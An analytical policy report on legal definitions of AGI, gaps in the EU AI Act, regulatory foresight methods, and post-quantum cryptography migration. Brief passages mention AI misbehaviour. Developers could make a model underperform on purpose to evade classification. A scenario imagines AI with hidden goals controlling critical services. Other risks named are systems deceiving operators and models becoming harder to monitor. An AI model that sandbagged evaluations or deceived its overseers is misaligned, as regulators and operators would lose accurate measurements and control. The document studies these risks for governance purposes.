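The choice of comparison group can change how a system is rated. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Todd defends this in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with people picked at random. DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model that answers tax questions better than 80% of those adults but only 30% of tax advisers would be above the median on the newer baseline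 and below it on the older one.

Burnell and colleagues say more about how to test. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would set tasks the system has never seen, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and have an independent party audit the results. The resulting profile would show where the system falls within the range of human performance on each faculty, but there would be no pass mark for AGI. Nobody can yet produce a full profile, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows) are mostly missing.

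*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a single score that gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

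Setting the legal line a little below 100% would be risky because, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. They also expect people to grade the systems by hand and accept that different graders may reach different totals. That variation is acceptable in research, but a company facing expensive legal duties would hire a stricter grader to keep its system's score below the line.

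Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI and co-authored both DeepMind papers, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It is easier to show that a system fails this definition than that it meets it. Morris and colleagues observe that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI. If a statute used this definition, a company would have a strong reason to look for such tasks, because one odd failure might free it from its legal duties. The same company would have the opposite incentive when seeking investors.

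OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". To apply this definition, a regulator would need data on a large part of the labour market. Morris and colleagues add that a system produces economic value only once people use it, which may be long after it becomes capable of the work, so a duty to test before release could hardly depend on that value. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a simpler measure, $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions.

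Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, has suggested a quite different test, which Kanchwala reports as the "Einstein Test" in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. This is appealing as a scientific experiment but close to useless as a legal test, because almost no human would pass and because the regulator would be examining a specially trained model rather than the one on sale. A single later physics text in the training data could also spoil the result.

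| Definition | What a regulator would measure | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Ten abilities, with full marks needed on all | A well-educated adult |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Whether testers can find a typical human task that the system fails | People in general |
| OpenAI's charter | The share of valuable work that the system does better | Workers |
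| Hassabis's test | Whether a model limited to 1911 knowledge derives general relativity | Albert Einstein |

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful case because much of the evidence about it is public. AGI Society lists Astra's scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated business tasks. ARC Prize also tested it on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must discover the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

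On DeepMind's scale, a regulator could make a reasonable case that Astra is Competent AGI. It is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and adapts to new environments efficiently. The case is weaker for computer and office work, where the published scores don't show how skilled workers would do on the same tasks. But the level requires good performance only on most tasks, so a system can reach it despite some bad failures. The title of a note from the consultancy Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, states much the same conclusion.

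Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, however, Astra is probably not AGI. They have not published a score for it, but even with full marks on nine of the ten abilities, it would total 90% and fall short of AGI if it were no better than GPT-5 at storing lasting memories.

Astra can meet one definition but not the other, even if everyone agrees about what it can do, because one requires most abilities and the other requires all of them.

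The zero for memory is also disputable, because a company can give a model a file of notes to write in and read back later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a missing ability, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are becoming hard to separate. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it, but 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A statute would have to specify which set-ups counted, and a customer might turn a system into a legal AGI by adding a tool.

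Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried a similar exercise with more definitions, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally is weak evidence.

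Part of that analysis is also already dated. One of the three families under which the claim failed measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. It relied on earlier ARC tests, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Astra now scores close to the maximum on a later version. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reports that ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's view that there will probably "never be a single test". If a legislature had defined AGI by an ARC score in 2025, a system might now legally count as AGI without the test's makers recognising it as such.

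### What existing law says

The AI Act does not use AGI as a category. Its definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", which refers to breadth. The bar is low, as Recital 98 suggests that a model meets it if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and few people would say it matched a human adult.

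Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws the same distinction between generality and ability in an article by Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago, because the term required only generality. This is a minority use of the term, but it comes closest to what the AI Act regulates.

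The Act's stricter duties do depend on a model's level of ability, but the test of "high-impact capabilities" compares the model with the most advanced models, not with people. If the leading models became much better than people, a system that only equalled people might not have high-impact capabilities, even though it could do everything a person can. The compute presumption could still cover that system if its training used enough compute.

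American legislators have come closer to defining the idea. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals in open-ended settings, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

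The second feature is what most people would call AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and Morris and colleagues reserve it for systems that outperform everyone. Musser reports that people increasingly conflate AGI and superintelligence, and the bill's drafters seem to have done so too. A court applying the bill could find a system superintelligent because it was about as good as a person, provided it had the other two features.

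Little in the bill depends on the definition. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would assess and report on superintelligence. The defence authorisation law that Congress passed in December 2025 similarly told the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, with AGI among its subjects. Both texts require officials to study the idea, but neither makes a company's duties depend on it.

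Mahler's *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2022) is an early legal analysis of what the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would mean for AGI. Mahler found that the proposal directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. Mahler thought regulating existing narrow systems should come first, because nobody knew whether AGI was feasible and the scenarios in which it improves itself into a superintelligence were highly controversial.

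Lawmakers later added the general-purpose chapter, which deals with part of this gap. Recital 110 lists problems of control and self-copying models among the possible systemic risks. It is less clear how the Act's duties would work for a system with a human's range of abilities.

### The AI Act's duties and a general office worker

Suppose a company sells a system that can do almost any desk job and learns from the work that each customer gives it.

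Most of the duties for general-purpose models would still apply without much difficulty. The company could have a copyright policy, document the model and summarise its training content, whatever the system's abilities. But the documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, and the company could only write something as broad as "office work". The training summary would become less informative as the system learned from its customers.

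The duties for models with systemic risk also apply whether or not the model's purpose is known. The company would have to test the model, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the system from theft. These duties would be at least as important for a system with abilities as broad as a human's. Testing would cover less of what the system does, though, because a tester can try most kinds of loan applicant on a credit scorer but can't try most kinds of desk work on a general system.

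The Act's rules for high-risk systems work less well, because they depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind. The company could tell customers not to use the system for hiring. If an employer used it for hiring anyway, Article 25 would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to manage its risks and check the quality of training data that the employer has probably never seen. Because the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over its documentation.

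These rules also assume that the product stays much the same. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after any substantial modification. The Act exempts changes in systems that keep learning from reassessment only if the provider determined and documented those changes at the first assessment. A company can do that for a medical scanner that adjusts to each hospital's images, but not for everything an AI office worker might learn from a thousand employers. Regulators might reasonably insist that the company freeze the system's learning for high-risk uses, which would keep the rule workable but remove some of what customers were paying for.

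Human oversight is the hardest requirement to preserve. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. A recruiter who uses AI to rank 20 applicants can check the ranking by reading all 20 files. If the system instead wrote the advertisement, interviewed 5,000 people and negotiated the salary, the recruiter could still stop it but would have little basis for deciding when to do so.

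Morris and colleagues offer a partial solution by treating autonomy separately from ability. Their scale runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, and people can give a very capable system less autonomy than it could handle. A law could therefore limit a hiring system to the role of a consultant, which does substantial work only when a person asks for it. This rule would govern how people use the system, so no one would have to decide whether it was AGI.

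The Act also leaves a gap for systems that a company never sells. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the market. Recital 97 excludes a provider's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might use a human-level system this way for years, for instance to research its next model. Strong internal models already exist. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra.

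### Should AGI have its own regime?

Supporters of a special regime can point to these gaps. Most of them grow as systems become both broad and skilled, and a legislature could address them together instead of amending product rules one at a time. It could also prepare for the risks expected at particular stages. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job losses to become a concern at the Expert level, and the most extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators, at the Exceptional level and above.

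The argument about stages is rather speculative, since nobody has yet observed a general system at those levels. The argument from gaps is sounder, but the EU could address those gaps without defining AGI. It could extend the testing duties to internal models, or make providers share documents with customers who end up with high-risk duties.

Aguilera Briones gives a better reason for a public definition. Whoever defines AGI also decides when it has arrived, and at present that is largely the companies that sell it. A public body that could certify and revise a definition would take some of this power from them. Huang's three-word announcement illustrates the concern. But a statutory definition would help only if the regulator had its own tests and staff. Otherwise companies would supply the evidence and probably much of the definition too.

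Opponents usually begin with the lack of a sharp line. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser. Arbitrariness alone is a weak objection. The age of majority is also arbitrary, and the law manages with it because a birth certificate settles nearly every case. The more serious problem is that no comparable evidence exists to settle whether a system is AGI.

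Measurement is therefore the more serious problem. A regulator would have to classify each new model before or soon after release, possibly several times a year. Supporters of an AGI regime could say that judges would learn to handle the term, since courts already apply vague terms such as "negligence" with the help of expert witnesses, but negligence cases look back at a particular event. The developer could also make its model underperform on purpose. Secret tests and independent auditors, as Burnell and colleagues propose, would make this harder but would not settle whether "most" abilities are enough.

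Mahler's worry about neglecting existing AI rested partly on doubts about whether AGI was possible. That reason has lost most of its force now that serious people are arguing over whether AGI already exists. The practical concern remains, because an official who spends a year defining AGI cannot spend that year checking credit scorers for discrimination. The conflict is smaller for duties that serve both aims, such as reporting serious incidents, which is useful whether the system is a chatbot or something much more capable.

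A further objection, and a harder one to answer, is that human-level ability and danger may not arrive together. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could attack critical infrastructure, and note that such systems may come before AGI or after it. A model with no long-term memory might still help somebody make a virus, and a regime that applied only once a system reached AGI would not cover it. Supporters can correctly reply that an AGI regime need not replace other rules, but those other rules would then have to provide most of the protection against the worst risks.

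*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that, while regulators understand the risks of advanced AI poorly, they start mainly with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and make the rules more specific as knowledge improves. A precise legal threshold for AGI would reverse that order. A legislature could instead require developers to publish a cognitive profile of each leading model, without combining the scores into a single number. If the score for long-term learning then rose from near zero to the human range, regulators would know to review their rules for fixed models, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

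## Foresight methods and what each can tell a regulator

Regulators can respond to a jump in an AI's ability to learn, or to the first bank that uses a quantum computer to score loans, only if somebody notices the change and has already thought about what it would mean. Governments call most of this work foresight.

### Foresight and forecasting

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, describes it as a mental rehearsal for actions that governments would otherwise have to try in the real world.

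A forecast gives one outcome a date, a value or a probability. "There is a 20% chance that a bank will score loan applicants with a quantum computer by the end of 2028" is a forecast, and anyone can check in January 2029 whether a bank did so. In a foresight exercise, officials might work out what they would need if banks did this in 2028, or in 2045, or used quantum computers only to train ordinary models. That exercise can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. It is fairer to judge it by whether the officials went on to make better decisions, though that is much harder to establish.

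Anticipatory governance links foresight to action. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". The idea responds directly to Collingridge's dilemma. Guston, writing about nanotechnology, wanted to combine foresight with public engagement and closer work between natural and social scientists. Critics objected that the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, and the same objection applies to quantum AI.

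Fuerth argues that, besides a foresight system, a government needs a network that brings the findings into policy-making, feedback on how its policies perform, and an open-minded culture. Foresight on its own may achieve little. The US National Intelligence Council sometimes worked with hundreds of scholars for years on its long-range studies, yet Fuerth saw little sign that the studies affected how executive branch officials thought.

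The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) covers values, public engagement, flexible regulation and international cooperation as well as foresight. Its most practical part for a regulator is a three-step process: scan for weak signals, diagnose how worrying a technology is and whether it is ready for intervention, then appraise the serious cases with more experts and the public. The OECD expects the framework to work differently for quantum computing, whose risks and benefits are still speculative, than for synthetic biology, which industry already uses.

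*Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) applies similar ideas to the EU's quantum strategy. Its premise is that anticipation means building institutions' abilities, not predicting outcomes precisely. That is sensible, but a regulator still has to choose which methods to pay for.

### Horizon scanning

In horizon scanning, a team searches sources such as research papers, patents, investment data and job advertisements for early signs of change. It removes duplicates, rates each sign for likely importance and passes a short list to someone who can act on it. A regulator can learn from the list which developments have appeared, but not how far they will progress.

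The McGuinness Institute (2026), a New Zealand think tank, distinguishes conventional scanning from anticipatory scanning. Conventional scanning tends to respond once signals are fairly visible, while anticipatory scanning looks further ahead and draws on more varied people and sources. For AI, a conventional scan might cover the latest language models, and an anticipatory one would also include laboratories that grow neurons on chips.

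The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, did something close to a conventional scan in November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it presented the AI Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These subjects are urgent, but they mostly concern existing kinds of AI.

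False alarms are the usual weakness of scanning. Suppose a team finds 100 signals in a year, five of which will eventually matter. If it flags four of those five and 20% of the other 95, its director receives 23 warnings, 19 of them false, and may pay little attention to the next one. A stricter standard would produce fewer false warnings but might also remove one of the four good ones.

### Delphi studies

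A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send the experts a summary of the answers, and the experts can then revise their views. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. The traditional version aims for a consensus or a forecast. A Policy Delphi is for questions with no single correct answer, and its organisers try to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them.

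Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. Twelve people answered both, so the study had 29 participants.

In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. About a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to prove future-proof as general-purpose systems improved, about a quarter did not, and the rest gave the middle answer. The panel also wanted several things it did not expect to get. For example, 86% favoured robust global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely.

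In the second round, 18 people rated six ways of keeping the AI Act future-proof, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers added up the ratings for each one, so each total could range from 18 to 90.

| Way of keeping the Act future-proof | Total score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities to enforce it | 80 | 4.4 |
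| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 71 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 3.6 |
| The risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
| Technical standards written with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| National regulatory sandboxes and test-beds | 61 | 3.4 |

A delegated act lets the Commission change certain parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, and an implementing act sets detailed rules for applying the law. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.

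The panel therefore thought that staff and money for enforcement mattered more than the wording of the definition. One respondent wrote that a technology-neutral definition of AI "may be a red herring". Others wanted the AI Office to have a clearer mandate for foresight and horizon scanning.

Enforcement's first place looks fairly secure, since 12 of the 18 people gave it the highest rating. The order lower down means very little. The technology-neutral definition and sandboxes are only four points apart, and one person changing a rating from 5 to 1 could erase that gap.

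Only two answers in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation, and 80% of the second-round panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The researchers think the imbalance matters less for the result on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company can want clear rules without wanting more inspectors.

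The study also departed from the usual Delphi procedure. The second questionnaire referred only to general findings from the first, and new people could join, so the results don't show whether experts would have changed their minds after seeing each other's answers in full. More importantly, the scores are ratings of opinion. Nobody compared laws that had well-funded regulators with laws that had neutral definitions to find out which lasted longer. The 81% is the share of a small panel that considered an outcome likely, not the probability that it will happen.

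A regulator can still learn much from the disagreements. For example, 58% of the second-round panel supported regulating the chips and computing power behind AI, but Ojanen and colleagues warn that such rules could quickly become obsolete if the technical paradigm changes. They suggest this as a subject for a later Delphi study.

### Scenarios

Scenarios are detailed descriptions of several different futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, has five. The office developed its method with more than 70 experts for an earlier set in 2023. It chose five factors that were important and uncertain, such as AI's capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that made little sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026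 edition made job losses a separate sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios.

The scenarios leave out British government action so that departments can add their own policies and see how they would fare. One such policy might be a rule that relies only on a training-compute threshold. In the Open Frontier scenario, freely downloadable models nearly match the best commercial ones and many companies compete, so the regulator has far more developers to find. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and developers look for new designs that depend less on scaling laws, so a breakthrough could come from a model well below the threshold. In Take-Off, the leading systems would probably be far above the threshold, but they have hidden goals and control critical services, so identifying them would not solve much. In at least two of these futures, the regulator would need another way to find capable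 models.

The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. A department can therefore test a plan against the Take-Off scenario but can't learn from the scenarios how much of its budget to spend preparing for it. Without likelihoods, readers may treat the middle scenario as the forecast.

Scenarios also tend to stay close to what seems plausible at the time of writing. At the lowest point on the office's capability scale for 2030, AI can support scientific discoveries but not drive breakthroughs on its own. Three months after the scenarios came out, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so that lowest point may already be too low.

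The larger problem for a regulator concerned about new paradigms is that these exercises focus mainly on the speed of progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A useful fifth scenario would have progress continue at the same speed but leading models keep learning after release. Safety tests before release would then become less informative, even though the pace of progress had not changed.

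### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely worded questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over many questions, the organisers learn whose forecasts deserve more weight, which a Delphi study does not measure.

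The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on AI and other catastrophic risks in 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting short-term questions. They made forecasts alone and then debated in teams. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups, and no one can score these forecasts for decades.

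Tournaments work better for nearer questions, such as whether any company will rent out a quantum computer of a certain size by the end of 2028. Even there, the need for a clear answer favours things that are easy to count, such as qubits, over things that are harder to count, such as unfair decisions. Scores are also of little use for judging forecasts of rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, so a single question hardly distinguishes them, although a regulator might prepare very differently for those two risks.

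### Trend extrapolation

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst chooses a measure, fits a line or curve to past values and extends it. The Government Office for Science cites an example from METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, measured by how long each task would take a person. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

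That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, which gives a doubling time of

23 × log 2 / log 180 ≈ 3.1 months.

At this rate, the length would reach about 180 hours by February 2027, more than a month of full-time work. If it doubled every six months instead, it would reach 48 hours by then. After three years, the first projection gives roughly 20 working years and the second roughly 19 working weeks. Extrapolation can help a regulator plan next year's tests, but it is a poor basis for a law meant to last a decade.

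The Government Office for Science warns that METR's tasks are structured and easy to check, unlike much office work, and that performance on them does not directly show how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

Extrapolation is particularly difficult for a new paradigm because it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Even a change within the present paradigm can break a trend. OpenAI's pretraining losses fell seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so a forecast based on the earlier figures would have been badly wrong within months.

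### Roadmaps and readiness levels

A technology roadmap starts with a goal and works back through the parts it requires, with a date for each. The OECD lists roadmaps among the ways to shape a technology early, since a government can use one to decide what research to fund. Companies publish them too. In June 2025 IBM announced plans for a quantum computer in 2029 with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million gates, and one in 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion.

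Readiness levels rate how mature each part of a system is. NASA's scale runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (successful use in the field), with 3 marking a proof of concept and 6 a demonstration in realistic conditions. A system is only as ready as its least mature essential part. Companies already rent out quantum computers, but Zhao and colleagues tested their method for classifying data only in simulation. Even on an excellent quantum computer, a credit scorer that depended on that method would be at about level 3.

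Roadmaps tend to be optimistic, partly because companies also write them for customers and investors. A regulator can treat IBM's 2029 date as an early estimate and ask what would have to go right. Readiness levels measure maturity, not harm, so a credit scorer at level 9 might work reliably and still discriminate. The scale also suits hardware better than software, because a company can release a new model to millions of customers within days of finishing it.

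### A yearly scan for quantum AI

A national regulator could combine these methods in a yearly scan. It would choose a few indicators and decide in advance what level of each would prompt action and what that action would be.

| Indicator | Level that prompts action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for rent | 60 logical qubits, with fewer than one error per million gates | Rent time on the machine and train a small team to repeat companies' runs |
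| Learning from ordinary data | A quantum model on real hardware beats the best ordinary methods on records such as loans or medical scans, and a second team confirms it | Pay specialists to try to match it on an ordinary computer, and draft guidance on whether such models count as AI |
| Decisions about people | One company uses a quantum computer to train or run a high-risk system | Ask for its test results and records, including the number of runs behind each decision |
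| Generality | One quantum model does several distinct tasks well | Alert the AI Office and propose a way to count training compute |

The hardware level is based on two facts about quantum models. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer than 60 logical qubits for their tests, and direct simulation becomes impractical at around 50 qubits, because storing 2^50 amplitudes at 16 bytes each takes about 18 million gigabytes. Beyond that point, the regulator may need a quantum computer to check a company's results. The limit on errors is a matter of judgement, but some limit is necessary because companies count logical qubits in different ways, and a large number of unreliable ones would be of little use.

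The second indicator requires a repeat result because classical methods often catch up, as Ewin Tang's did after two years. The regulator may not need to wait that long before preparing guidance, but it should before asking for a new law.

A single case is enough for the third indicator, because one bank could reject thousands of people, and this would harm them whether or not its quantum model was better than an ordinary one.

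Each spring, two or three officials would collect the figures from papers, companies' roadmaps and a questionnaire to cloud providers and lenders. They could then show the results to a small Delphi panel of physicists, bankers and discrimination lawyers, and ask what the list had missed. Forecasters in a tournament could estimate when each level was likely to be reached. The regulator would publish the results. If it did not take a planned action, a named official would have to explain why within 60 days.

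The experiments by Huang's team and Zhao's team would not yet prompt action on the second indicator, because the first used specially designed patterns and the second used simulated qubits. The officials would record both results and check the following year whether anyone had run Zhao's method on an actual quantum computer.

Most of the actions are cheap because some of the alarms will be false. If the hardware proves useless for AI, the regulator will have wasted some rented computer time and a training course. The third indicator is the least reliable, since a bank might answer the questionnaire dishonestly or not know that its software supplier uses a quantum computer. A yearly scan seems reasonable for quantum hardware, whose makers plan years ahead, but it would be too infrequent for the abilities that METR measures, which could double nearly four times between scans.

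### Who does this work now

In the EU, the AI Office both follows the technology and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it can act on its findings fairly directly. Uuk also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on 1 June. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting in October on loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

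artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the panel's powers. By a simple majority, it can send the AI Office a formal alert that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, ask the provider to take measures or put the model in the systemic-risk class. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

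These alerts concern only general-purpose models. A narrow quantum credit scorer would fall to national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The panel may help those authorities if they ask, but it cannot issue a formal alert about such a system. This gap is awkward because a new paradigm could well begin with narrow products. The Commission's list of expertise for the panel includes measuring compute, but not quantum or brain-like hardware.

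The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes a group that advises governments on possible milestones in advanced AI, its risks and benefits, and policy options. The group cannot order companies or governments to do anything. Its influence comes from governments that choose to copy its work, as many did with the OECD's definition of AI.

Britain's Government Office for Science is in a similar position within its own government. Departments have used its earlier scenarios to test their policies, but the new edition begins with a notice that it is "not a statement of policy", and no department has to change a plan that performs badly in such a test.

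The US Congress ordered the Defense Department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the committee to study technologies that could lead to AGI, including world models, neuromorphic computing and new chip designs. This list is better for finding a new paradigm than the subjects of the AI Office's November review. Lawfare points out that the law does not define AGI, but the lack of a definition matters less for a study than it would for a legal duty.

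The committee's work can shape how the Defense Department buys, uses and controls AI, but the law gives it no power over private developers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget. Its senior members, who include the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer, may be tempted to delegate the work to people with less authority. By 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, although the department did not have to announce it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, more than a year before IBM plans to have its 200-qubit machine.

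## When regulating early has worked and when forecasts have failed

IBM's planned 200 logical qubits would probably be too few to break the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets, but governments have been preparing since 2016 for a machine that could. No AI rule has a comparable history, so this preparation is the best available case for acting before a technology arrives.

### Post-quantum cryptography

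RSA encryption relies on a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone may know N, but reading encrypted messages requires the primes, and ordinary computers take far too long to find them when N has hundreds of digits. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly.

To factor a number N, Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N, where a is a number that shares no factor with N. With N = 15 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern's length r is 4. When r is even, the largest number that divides both N and a^(r/2) − 1 is usually one of the factors, and a^(r/2) + 1 usually gives the other in the same way. In this example a^(r/2) is 4, which gives the factors 3 and 5. For a real encryption key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary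 computer to follow. A quantum computer can find its length without going through it step by step, because the amplitudes for wrong lengths cancel out.

In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose replacement cryptographic methods that would run on ordinary computers and withstand attacks by quantum ones. It accepted 69 entries the following year and published them for anyone to attack, and many failed. Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key in a weekend. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another surviving entry, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core.

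NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. Two rely on lattice problems, and the third uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. In March 2025 the agency chose a backup based on different mathematics, in case someone finds a serious weakness in the lattice method for exchanging keys.

As of December 2026, the migration is well under way but unfinished. Browsers and large web companies moved first. By October 2025, post-quantum key exchange protected more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic. Digital signatures and equipment that is hard to update, such as satellites and industrial controllers, are further behind. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set a 2035 goal for federal systems, and the EU's proposed Quantum Act would add deadlines for member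 states.

Nobody in 2016 knew when a code-breaking quantum computer would exist or what kind of qubit it would use, and it mattered surprisingly little. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and keep it until a machine can read it. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting problem as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to change the encryption, and z is how long until the machine exists, all in years. If the inequality holds, some data will be exposed. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs seven years to replace its systems will have some records exposed if the machine arrives within 32 years, so forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 years would all lead to the same advice.

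Cryptographers also knew exactly which calculation would do the harm. They could build and test the remedy on ordinary computers years before anyone could build a quantum computer capable of the attack. The competition cost little, since universities and companies did most of the work and nobody had to stop using RSA in the meantime. But in 2024 the White House estimated that the migration itself would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, not counting national security systems.

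It is too early to call the effort a complete success, because the new standards rely on problems that nobody has proved to be hard and cannot protect data that attackers have already copied. But the replacements existed before the machine did, which is more than most early regulation achieves. It helped that NIST was changing the cryptography that quantum computers would attack rather than regulating the computers themselves, so it never had to define a quantum computer or decide how large was too large.

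### Export limits on quantum computers

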